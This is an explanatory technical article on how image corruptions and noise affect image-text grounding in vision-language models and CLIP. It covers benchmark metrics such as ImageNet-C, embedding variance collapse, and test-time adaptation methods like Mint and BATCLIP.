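# How Image Noise Affects Image-Text Grounding in Multimodal Models

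## Grounding, noise and how their relation is tested

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text and produces text. People use VLMs to ask what a photograph shows, read labels and documents, or solve problems that come with a diagram. Grounding is the dependence of the model's answer on what the image shows. A model can often answer correctly without grounding. For example, a model that ignores a photograph of a banana and says the banana is yellow will usually be right. A model's language prior is the answer it would give from the text and its training alone.

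Everyday images are rarely clean. Dim light adds grain, a moving hand adds blur, and file compression discards detail. When a VLM reads a clean picture correctly but fails on the damaged one, the damage may have removed the answer from the picture. Alternatively, the answer may still be there, but the damage may have disrupted cross-modal alignment, which is the match between the model's representation of an image and its representation of text that describes it. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the model processes an image.

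### Patches, projector and language model

Most VLMs pass an image through an image encoder, a projector and a language model, in that order. The usual encoder is a Vision Transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch much as a language model treats a word. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, cut into patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, yields

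$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. The encoder writes out the colour values of a patch as one long list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, and adds a second learned vector that marks where in the image the patch sits. Layers of attention follow. In each layer, every patch's vector takes in a weighted mix of the other patches' vectors, so the final vector for a patch of fur can also reflect the ear beside it. The open model LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels and produces a grid of 24 by 24 patches, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Each of the 576 patches is 14 pixels on a side and holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

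A language model cannot read these vectors as they stand, because it has learned to read the embeddings of words (an embedding is the vector by which a model represents a text or an image). The projector translates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single learned matrix $W$ for this in the first LLaVA model:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's patch vectors and $H_v$ for the same vectors converted to the format of word embeddings. Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only $W$, on 595,000 images with captions. They then trained $W$ and the language model together, for the chat version on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, with the encoder still frozen. The projector learns to translate the vectors that its training images produce, so it is not guaranteed to translate a vector well when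 noise has moved it away from those.

The language model receives the translated patch vectors and the question as one sequence. In Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, the patch vectors simply sit in the context like the embedding of any other token (a word or piece of a word), as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it. The model then writes its answer token by token. For an image $v$ and a question $q$, the probability of an answer $x_1, \dots, x_L$ is

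$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid v,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid v,\, q,\, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The probability of each token depends on the image, the question and the text the model has already written. If the image becomes uninformative, the model still produces a fluent answer, but relies on the language prior to do so.

Newer models keep this order but change the details. Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each vector that reaches its language model therefore represents a block of 56 by 56 pixels. A language model cannot use detail that the merging step discards. *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence of encoder, merging step, projector and language model in a system that follows the more recent Qwen3.5.

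### CLIP's two encoders

CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, and neither generates text. Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes the vectors of all mismatched pairs apart.

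To classify a photograph, the user supplies the candidate labels, usually inside a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP encodes the photograph as $v$ and each sentence as $t_k$, and measures the angle between them by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v,t_k)=\frac{v\cdot t_k}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}, \qquad p_k=\frac{e^{\,s\cos(v,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(v,t_j)}}$$

The model picks the label with the highest similarity. The scale $s$, which is learned in training and capped at 100, amplifies small differences in similarity. If $s$ is 100 and the photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and 0.23 to "cat", the odds are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the dog. Noise that moves each similarity by 0.01 towards the other produces a tie. The method works well on clean photographs. CLIP chose the right category out of ImageNet's 1,000 for 76.2% of images, without using any of ImageNet's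 labelled training images.

CLIP is useful for studying noise because it labels an image only by matching it to text, so a wrong label means that the match has failed. It is also a component of many VLMs, including LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder. But noise that makes CLIP fail does not necessarily make LLaVA fail. LLaVA uses the grid of patch vectors, which may keep detail that CLIP's single summary vector drops, and its language model can rely on a prior that CLIP does not have.

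### Signal-to-noise ratio and fine detail

Noise in the strict sense is a random change to each pixel, and it has a natural measure. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the useful part of an input divided by the power of the noise. For an image a convenient choice of power is the variance of the pixel values, the square of their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR\ in\ decibels}=10\log_{10}\mathrm{SNR}$$

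A signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels (dB) means that signal and noise have equal power, and each increase of 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel of an image, such as one whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Standard deviation of the noise | SNR | SNR in dB | Noise left after averaging over a 14-by-14 patch |
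|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 14 | 0.0036 |
| 0.1 | 6.25 | 8 | 0.0071 |
| 0.2 | about 1.6 | 2 | 0.014 |

The figures ignore clipping. Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the real noise in very dark and very bright areas is somewhat smaller and asymmetric. Definitions of signal-to-noise ratio also vary. Some work on imaging divides the mean pixel value by the standard deviation, so a figure in decibels is hard to interpret without its definition.

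The last column of the table shows why heavy grain does little harm to some questions. The average of $n$ independent random numbers has a standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than that of a single one. A 14-by-14 patch has 196 pixels, and $\sqrt{196}=14$, so averaging over the patch cuts the standard deviation of the strongest noise in the table from 0.2 to 0.014. The average brightness of an evenly lit patch stays the same.

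An encoder does not literally average. Its first layer computes many learned weighted sums of the pixels in a patch, and later layers combine them across patches. Still, the arithmetic sets a limit. For a shape of $n$ pixels that differs from its background by a contrast $a$, the best possible weighted sum stands above the noise by a factor of

$$\frac{a\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}.$$

With a contrast of 0.25 and noise of 0.2, an object that fills 100 patches stands out from the noise by a factor of 175. The crossbar that separates a small "e" from a "c" may cover four pixels, which gives a factor of only 2.5. A page of print has hundreds of these crossbars, so some will be misread. Noise should therefore affect fine detail, such as small print, at much lower levels than it affects large objects.

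Evidence from real footage supports the same order, though it involves more than grain. In *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026), volunteers filmed packaging, books and other objects with text on them while walking backwards, so that the same words shrank over the clip from a median height of 28.0 pixels to 10.9. VLMs began to misread the text at a height of around 20 pixels. On clean, computer-drawn eye charts, most of the models read reliably until the text shrank to about 5 pixels. The fourfold gap is only a rough measure of the effect of blur, camera shake and video compression, since an eye chart is also easier to read than a crowded label.

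### Corruption, severity and ImageNet-C

Blur has no comparably simple SNR. One can treat the difference between the blurred and original images as noise, but it depends on the picture. Blurring a blank wall changes nothing, but blurring a page of print may make the text unreadable. Compression errors also depend on the content, and they are not independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging may not remove them. SNR fails completely as a measure of geometric distortion. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel from one extreme to the other, although the pattern is intact.

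Benchmarks therefore speak of corruptions, meaning non-adversarial distortions of an input, and of severity, the strength setting of a corruption, ordered by how degraded the image looks to people. The model for most of them is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions from four families to the validation photographs of ImageNet:

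- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train a network on these versions, because the benchmark is meant to test networks on corruptions they haven't seen. It measures average performance, whereas an adversarial test searches for the small change that most harms a particular classifier's performance.

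Scores need some adjustment before anyone can average them, since fog hides more of an object than a change of brightness does. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a classifier's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the five error rates and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older classifier that serves as the yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

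The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a stronger network, scored 76.7, and its scores on individual corruptions ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur.

That looks like progress in robustness, but on clean photographs ResNet-50 already made far fewer errors, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. To separate the two effects Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error first:

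$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

By this measure, they found almost no change from AlexNet to ResNet. ResNet started with higher accuracy but lost about as much.

Severity levels have a weakness that matters more for VLMs than it did for ImageNet classifiers. They rank images only within one type of corruption, so severity 3 fog is not necessarily equivalent to severity 3 blur. The ranking is also based on human vision and may not match what is hard for a model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that how bad an image looks only weakly predicts how much accuracy a VLM loses.

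### Beyond the accuracy drop

An image classifier relies almost entirely on the image. A VLM can also use the question, and often a list of possible answers, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show how much of the image's contribution was lost. Suppose noise lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%. If the model scores 55% with the image removed, the image contributed 25 points and the noise removed 20 of them. If it scores 25% without the image, the noise removed 20 of 55 points. Saxena and colleagues use the accuracy without the image, called the no-image baseline, to define two measures, visual gain and relative corruption error.

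The no-image baseline is easier to interpret alongside the chance level. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten options each, blind guessing earns about 10%. In Saxena and colleagues' results, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% with clean images and 23.8% with none. The question text alone was therefore enough to more than double the chance score, and the clean images added only 11.4 points that noise could remove. A model that scores below its no-image baseline would have done better to ignore the image, and one that scores at chance is no longer benefiting from the question text either. The no-image baseline can underestimate a model's language prior, because a question about a missing image is an unusual input and the model may refuse to answer it.

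Accuracy can also stand still while answers move. Take 1,000 questions, and let noise spoil 80 correct answers and correct 60 wrong ones. Accuracy falls by two points, yet at least 140 answers have changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich anticipated this with a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which counts changed answers and takes no account of whether they are right. For $m$ photographs, each with a clean version $x_1$ and noisy versions $x_2,\dots,x_n$, the flip probability of a classifier $f$ is

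$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)\neq f\big(x_1^{(i)}\big)\right].$$

When a VLM samples its words at random, some of its answers will change even between two runs on the same clean image, so an accurate count of the answers that image noise changes has to subtract those.

A stable answer does not prove grounding, because the model may have ignored the image rather than recognized its content despite the noise. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, argue that questions whose answers never change make up much of the usual test sets and hide the differences between models. They ran three small VLMs on about 4,000 multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions, dropped the questions on which no answer changed, and kept 849 after a further selection for variety. The remaining questions separate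 models better, but they are ones on which small models are known to change their answers, so losses on them are probably larger than on ordinary questions.

### Lost, unused or unnoticed

When a noisy image does lead to a wrong answer, three questions remain, and they call for different experiments.

The encoder, projector and language model form a chain in which each stage receives information about the image only from the stage before it. By the data-processing inequality, no stage can restore image information that an earlier one failed to pass on. If noise has erased printed text from the pixels, even a perfect model can only guess the words. If the text survives in the pixels but not in the encoder's output, a better encoder might help but a better language model would not. Researchers look for where the loss occurs with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal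 features to test what information those features hold. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that stage, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is absent, since a more powerful probe might have found it.

Work by Tang and Shin suggests that models can fail to use information that is present in an image. They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL further on their footage and tested them on clips that neither had seen. On text of 20 pixels or less, the score for correctly transcribed words rose by 14.2 points for the smaller model and 9.9 for the larger, although the pixels held no more information than before. Tang and Shin also found that attention had moved from the large print to the fine print that the original models skip. The extra training may have taught the models to guess what packaging usually says, since some of the training labels include words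 that are no longer legible in the frame. But the trained models inserted fewer words that were not there, and they also gained about 7 points on the smallest letters of the eye charts, where there should be little to guess from. This suggests that at least part of the gain came from better reading.

A more direct test is to intervene in the model while it runs. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied three VLMs that reason at length before answering, and located the steps at which attention to the image suddenly rises. Blocking attention to the image at those steps lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 points at randomly chosen other steps. In wrong answers, artificially boosting attention at the corresponding steps raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while boosting it at random steps lowered accuracy by 0.6. The experiment shows that a VLM can fail to use information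 its encoder has provided. It did not depend on damaged images, and it leaves open how often noise is the reason.

Does the model know that information is missing? "Know" is shorthand here for something measurable: confidence that falls along with accuracy, or an answer that admits the picture is unclear. Sui and colleagues measured the confidence of 13 VLMs from the probabilities $p_k$ that each model gives to the $K$ options of a question. Their measure of uncertainty is

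$$S=\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k}{\log K},$$

which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. Averaged over all corruptions, Gemma 3 lost 6.1 points of accuracy, from a clean score of 42.8%, while its uncertainty went from 0.079 to just 0.090. It was wrong more often than right and remained almost certain. Qwen2.5-VL lost more, 11.5 points, and its uncertainty rose by 0.071. In all 13 models the gap between confidence and correctness widened. These figures come from forced choices, however, with no option to decline, and a model that is overconfident among four given answers might still say, if a user asked it openly, that the photograph is too blurred to read.

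## CLIP's image embeddings on corrupted photographs

CLIP often fails to match a corrupted photograph with the right caption. In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a CLIP model whose image encoder is ViT-B/16, a mid-sized Vision Transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, fell from 90.1% on clean images to 37.92% under Gaussian noise at the highest of five severities.

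That was the worst of the 15 corruptions, which are the same as in ImageNet-C. The mildest, a change of brightness, left accuracy at 84.45%, and the average across all 15 was 61.16%. The model did worse with more categories. At the highest severity, its average accuracy on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 was 35.79%, compared with 66.6% on clean images. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it was 24.51%, compared with 67.7% on clean images.

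Grain harms the recognition of whole objects here partly because CIFAR photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels. CLIP enlarges them to 224 by 224, so each grain becomes a square seven pixels wide. A patch 16 pixels wide then averages over about five independent grains, instead of the 256 it would contain if each grain were one pixel.

A noisy photograph of a dog might match "a photo of a dog corrupted by Gaussian noise" better than "a photo of a dog". In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested captions that name the corruption on ImageNet-C, using an openly trained copy of CLIP. These captions, averaged over ten synonyms, gave 22.70% accuracy, compared with 23.06% for the plain caption. Averaging over 80 general-purpose captions gave a slightly higher 23.97%.

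Naming the corruption in the caption may fail to help partly because CLIP is poor at matching corruptions to their names. When Adachi and colleagues tested whether the model could identify which of 15 corruptions a picture had, it was right 23.53% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. It recognized fog in 79% of cases and impulse noise in 0.2%. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the model recognized defocus blur 69% of the time, and naming it still lowered accuracy on those pictures from 28.18% to 26.53%. The way captions are scored may explain more. If the extra phrase adds roughly the same vector $u$ to every caption, every caption's score for an image $v$ changes by roughly the same amount, $v\cdot u$, and the ranking stays largely the same. The failure of these captions is therefore weak evidence about whether the image vector still contains the information needed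 to classify the picture.

### Variance within and between classes

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, looked at the image vectors themselves. Let $z_i$ be the vector of image $i$, scaled to length 1, $\bar z$ the average over all images, and $\bar z_c$ the average over the $N_c$ images of class $c$. With $C$ classes, the variance between classes and the variance within them are

$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert \bar z_c-\bar z\rVert^2,\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert z_i-\bar z_c\rVert^2 .$$

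Classification is easier when image embeddings vary a lot between classes and little within each class. Bao and colleagues used the true labels to compute both variances for CLIP in 76 settings of CIFAR-100-C, covering the clean images and 15 corruptions at five severities each. Both variances shrank as severity rose, under every corruption. CLIP's embeddings of corrupted images are therefore closer together, whether or not the images show the same kind of thing. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse.

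Across the 76 settings, between-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.95 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.93 on ImageNet-C, each with a different size of CLIP. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because accuracy declines with severity and will correlate with anything else that declines steadily with it. Even within-class variance, which ought to be low in a good embedding, had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy.

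The crowding of image embeddings under noise is well established. Adachi and colleagues measured it by averaging $e^{-\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2}$ over pairs of image embeddings, which gives 1 if all the embeddings are identical. The average rose from 0.513 on clean ImageNet photographs to 0.855 under Gaussian noise. If every pair were equally far apart, that would correspond to a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.67 to 0.92. In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) measured the same crowding in seven CLIP-like models with different training data, objectives and architectures.

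### Four components of an image vector

To explain why both variances fall, Bao and colleagues use a simplified model with two equally common classes. Before scaling, each image vector has four parts, in separate coordinates:

- a class signal, which is $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other
- irrelevant features such as the background: $d_{\text{irr}}$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random
- a shift $s\delta$, which is the same for every image
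- random noise: $d_{\text{noise}}$ entries, each $+s$ or $-s$ at random

The number $s$ is the severity of the corruption. Since each random entry has a fixed size, every image vector has the same squared length:

$$Z^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+s^2d_{\text{noise}}.$$

CLIP scales each vector to length 1, which here means dividing by $Z$. Over a large sample the random entries average out to zero and so do the two opposite class signals, so the overall average is just the shift, $s\delta/Z$. The average of one class is the shift plus that class's signal. The distance between a class average and the overall average is therefore $\lVert\mu\rVert/Z$, and the irrelevant features and the noise account for all the scatter around the class average. This gives the theorem:

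$$V_{\text{between}}\to\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{Z^2},\qquad V_{\text{within}}\to\frac{d_{\text{irr}}+s^2d_{\text{noise}}}{Z^2}.$$

The rest of the squared length, $s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2/Z^2$, comes from the part that all images share. It also equals the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen images. For example, the squared signal could be 20, the irrelevant dimension 60, the squared shift 30 and the noise dimension 10.

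| Severity $s$ | $Z^2$ | Between classes | Within classes | Shared by all images | Between ÷ within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 120 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 240 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both variances fall because the shift takes up a growing share of a fixed length. Without the shift, random noise would raise within-class variance above its clean-image level, to 100/120, or 0.83, at severity 2. Within-class variance falls only if $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ exceeds $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 d_{\text{noise}}/d_{\text{irr}}$, which is about 3.3 in this example. Since it did fall in the experiments, Bao and colleagues conclude that common corruptions often add a large shared shift.

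The measurements are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it. In the model, a corruption only adds to the vector, but real blur also removes detail, which would weaken the class signal. The model also assumes that the vectors of clean images have no common component, but real CLIP vectors are close together even for clean images. If a corruption weakened the class signal and the irrelevant features relative to what all images already had in common, both variances would shrink without any new shift.

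### Shared shift and random noise

The last column of the table leads to an inference that Bao and colleagues do not draw. Dividing one variance by the other cancels $Z^2$:

$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{within}}}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{d_{\text{irr}}+s^2d_{\text{noise}}}.$$

However large the shared shift becomes, it leaves the classes as far apart, relative to the spread within each class, as they were on clean images. All the decline in the last column comes from the random noise.

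A shared shift can still ruin CLIP's labels, because CLIP compares images with captions and not with each other. The shift adds $s\,\delta\cdot t_k/Z$ to the score of caption $t_k$. That amount is the same for every image but differs from caption to caption. Suppose the class signal puts "dog" 2 points ahead of "cat" on dog photographs, before division by $Z$, and the shift favours "cat" by 1.5 points per unit of severity. At severity 1 dogs still win by half a point. At severity 2 the shift favours "cat" by 3 points, and every dog becomes a cat. Nothing about the dogs has been lost, and subtracting the shared vector from every image would correct all the labels. This is misalignment in the strict sense. (Division by $Z$ does no such harm. It shrinks all the scores of an image equally, which makes CLIP less confident but leaves the winner unchanged.)

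Random noise differs from image to image, so no single subtraction can remove it. Where it drowns out the class signal, information is lost. One qualification is needed, because the theorem puts the noise in coordinates of its own. A classifier that knew which coordinates held the class signal could ignore the rest and would never make a mistake. Noise destroys information only when some of it falls along the class signal itself, as it surely does in a real encoder. Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Panda*, work out that case in one dimension. If the class signal follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and the noise one with standard deviation $s$, the sign of their sum gives the right class with probability

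$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac1s ,$$

which is 75% at $s=1$ and about 65% at $s=2$.

There is evidence that some of CLIP's loss of accuracy on corrupted images comes from a shift that their embeddings share. Deng and colleagues compared CLIP's predictions on CIFAR-10-C with the true mix of classes and found that every type of corruption pushed the predictions towards certain classes. They then tried to subtract the shift. Their method cuts a batch of corrupted images into patches and shuffles the patches into new images, which keep the corruption but show no recognizable object. It then averages the embeddings of these shuffled images and subtracts a multiple of that average from each real image's embedding, without changing the model's weights.

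Subtracting the estimated shift raised accuracy from 59.0% to 61.6% on CIFAR-10-C, from 31.8% to 33.4% on CIFAR-100-C and from 24.5% to 26.2% on ImageNet-C. The same model scores 88.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the correction recovered 2.6 of the 29.3 points lost. This gain probably understates the effect of the misalignment. The scrambled images contain edges that photographs don't have, which makes their average an imperfect estimate of the shift, and the same blur may move the embeddings of a portrait and a landscape in somewhat different directions. Still, even a rough estimate should have recovered more than a tenth of the lost accuracy if a single vector explained most of the loss.

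Kang and Guo prove what happens in the extreme case. If every image vector lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one direction, and one caption leads all others along that direction by $\rho>2\varepsilon$, then every image gets that caption. Of $K$ classes, this one receives an average probability of at least

$$1-(K-1)\,e^{-(\rho-2\varepsilon)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is CLIP's temperature, the inverse of the scale that amplifies its similarities. The condition is much stricter than anything in the measurements. Even under Gaussian noise, with a typical similarity of 0.92 between images, the vectors lie about 0.29 from their common direction, so one caption would need a lead of more than 0.57. At CLIP's scale of 100 such a lead would make the model certain. The model that Adachi and colleagues tested was anything but certain. Its predictions under Gaussian noise had an average entropy of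 3.77, equivalent to an even spread over about 43 classes, compared with about two on clean images. A shared shift therefore biases CLIP's answers without dictating them.

Adachi and colleagues favour lost information as the explanation. By the data-processing inequality, the embedding cannot hold more information about the original photograph than the corrupted image does, and they treat the crowding of the vectors as a sign that it holds less. But the inequality sets only an upper limit and does not show how much of the remaining information CLIP loses. Crowding is an ambiguous sign because a harmless shift shared by all the vectors also produces it.

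More direct evidence comes from a linear probe, a classifier that Adachi and colleagues trained on the corrupted images' vectors without captions, using ten labelled examples per class. If misalignment with the captions were the main problem, the probe should have done well. It reached 20.73% accuracy on ImageNet-C, below the 23.09% that CLIP reached with its captions. This is only weak evidence against misalignment as the main problem, though, because ten examples per class are few for telling 1,000 classes apart.

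### Adapting the encoder with Mint

Researchers can also test whether the information is still recoverable by adjusting the encoder. One way is test-time adaptation, which adjusts a few of a model's parameters on unlabelled inputs while the model is in use. A common method, Tent, makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts, which reinforces errors when most predictions are wrong. In tests by Maharana and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, Tent raised accuracy under changed brightness from 84.45% to 91.83% but lowered it under Gaussian noise from 37.92% to 15.49%.

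Mint, the method of Bao and colleagues, instead increases the variance between classes. Without true labels it has to rely on pseudo-labels, which are CLIP's own predictions. It changes only the weights of the LayerNorm layers, which bring the entries of a vector to a standard scale and then multiply each entry by a learned weight. It handles a batch of images, 20 by default, as follows:

1. CLIP encodes the batch and gives each image a pseudo-label.
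2. Mint updates a running average of all image vectors so far, and one for each pseudo-class. This is the mean accumulator. Without it, most classes in a batch of 20 would have a single image, and the class average would be that image.
3. Mint calculates which change in the LayerNorm weights would move each vector away from the overall average and towards the average of its pseudo-class.
4. It averages this change with those from earlier batches, which smooths out the errors of any one batch, and takes one step. This is the gradient accumulator.
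5. The adjusted encoder labels the batch, using caption vectors that Mint has mixed with the class averages. Mint then resets the encoder but keeps both accumulators.

In the four-part model, this suppresses the shared shift even when many pseudo-labels are wrong. The shift takes up part of each vector's length but adds nothing to the distance between class averages, so reducing its weights always increases the variance between pseudo-classes. Bao and colleagues prove that the weights of the class signal also rise if the predictions depend more on that signal than on background and noise. Kang and Guo object that the shift biases the pseudo-classes, so Mint spreads the vectors around skewed averages. Their method therefore also steers the overall mix of predicted classes towards an estimate made before adaptation.

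Bao and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP at the highest severity and adapted them to each corruption separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no adaptation | 88.3 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Corrupted, no adaptation | 59.0 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| Corrupted, seven captions averaged | 61.4 | 37.1 | 41.6 |
| Corrupted, Mint | 71.0 | 44.1 | 47.0 |
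| Clean, Mint | 91.6 | 74.1 | 75.6 |

Mint raised accuracy on corrupted images by 12.0 points on CIFAR-10, 8.3 on CIFAR-100 and 7.4 on ImageNet. Only part of this gain comes from countering the corruption, because Mint also improves accuracy on clean images, and it averages seven caption wordings, which alone adds 1.3 to 2.4 points. A stricter measure is how much the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy narrows when Mint is applied to both. The gap fell from 29.3 to 20.6 points on CIFAR-10 (a 30% reduction), from 32.6 to 30.0 on CIFAR-100 (8%), and from 33.4 to 28.6 on ImageNet (14%).

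When Bao and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions in one stream, the gains shrank to 6.9, 4.0 and 5.6 points. This is what we would expect from a shared shift, since fog and grain have no single shift in common. Among the individual corruptions on CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise showed the largest recovery, from 35.5% to 59.0%, although random noise might seem the most likely to cause irrecoverable loss. The likely reason is that the noise gives every image the same speckled texture, and an encoder that registers texture will shift all their embeddings in a similar way. On ImageNet-C, Mint gained only 5.6 points under the same noise, and when Adachi and colleagues tried Mint on their copy of CLIP, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose only from 6.08% to 8.05%. Under frosted-glass blur it rose from 11.89% to 28.49%, but under defocus blur it fell from 28.31% to 24.85%. So the type of corruption alone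 does not determine whether the loss is recoverable.

Maharana and colleagues compare the two possible repairs directly. Their method, BATCLIP, adjusts the LayerNorm weights of both encoders using two training objectives. One pulls the average embedding of each pseudo-class (the images CLIP gives the same label) towards its caption, and the other pushes the averages apart. On CIFAR-10-C, the pull towards captions alone gave 61.23% accuracy, practically the same as the 61.16% without adaptation, while separation alone gave 73.16%. This suggests that poor separation was a problem, but it is only weak evidence that distance from the captions was not. The pull relies on CLIP's own labels, so it draws a group of dogs mislabelled as cats towards "cat" and could hardly have corrected any bias.

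Most of the information Mint recovers was still present in the corrupted photographs, because the adapted encoder receives the same pixels as the original encoder. Some of the gain may come from the other images in the stream, since Mint uses their averages to estimate what each class tends to look like. Most of the recovered information also seems to have been lost inside the encoder, before the final vector. On CIFAR-10-C, subtracting a shared vector at the end recovered 2.6 points, while reweighting LayerNorm layers throughout the encoder recovered 9.6 points beyond the effect of the seven captions. Adapting only the encoder's last block gave 63.4%, compared with 71.0% from adapting every LayerNorm layer. In a related result, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compares many methods and finds that those that adjust normalization layers do much better on corruptions than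 on other image changes, such as unfamiliar styles. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) traces part of the weakness to CLIP's training on captions, which leaves it with less low-level visual structure than encoders trained on images alone.

Mint takes one small step per batch, guided by labels that are often wrong, so a method with better guidance might recover some of the remaining gap of 20 to 30 points. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much information corruption removed from the pixels.

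## A theory of noise in image-text training

The evidence on CLIP so far concerns noise in the images given to a trained model. Noise in the training data also matters because it affects which features the encoders learn. Huang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning*, analyse a simplified version of CLIP's training in which a network can reduce its training loss either by learning the feature that carries an example's label or by memorizing the noise in each example. They prove that the signal-to-noise ratio determines which of these happens, and that pairing a noisy modality (a type of data, such as images) with a cleaner one can change the outcome.

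### Signal and noise in each pair

Every example in the theory has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An image $x$ and its caption $\tilde x$ each consist of two separate vectors of $d$ numbers:

$$x=[\,y\mu,\ \xi\,],\qquad \tilde x=[\,y\tilde\mu,\ \tilde\xi\,].$$

The signal vector $\mu$ is the same for all images, and only its sign changes with the label. The noise vector $\xi$ is new for each image. Its entries come from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and have nothing to do with the label. The caption shares the image's label but has its own signal vector and its own, independent noise. Huang and colleagues define

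$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

The denominator is the typical length of a noise vector, so this SNR is a ratio of amplitudes, and its square is the usual ratio of powers. An SNR of 0.1 in this theory means the noise has 100 times the power of the signal.

Each encoder is a single layer of neurons. A neuron multiplies the signal part and the noise part by the same weights, sets negative results to zero and adds the two. As in CLIP's training, the contrastive loss pulls matches together and pushes non-matches apart, but here the non-matches always have the opposite label. Ren and Li (2023), in *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning*, prove for a similar model that training on matches alone can produce encoders whose outputs agree but represent little besides the strongest feature.

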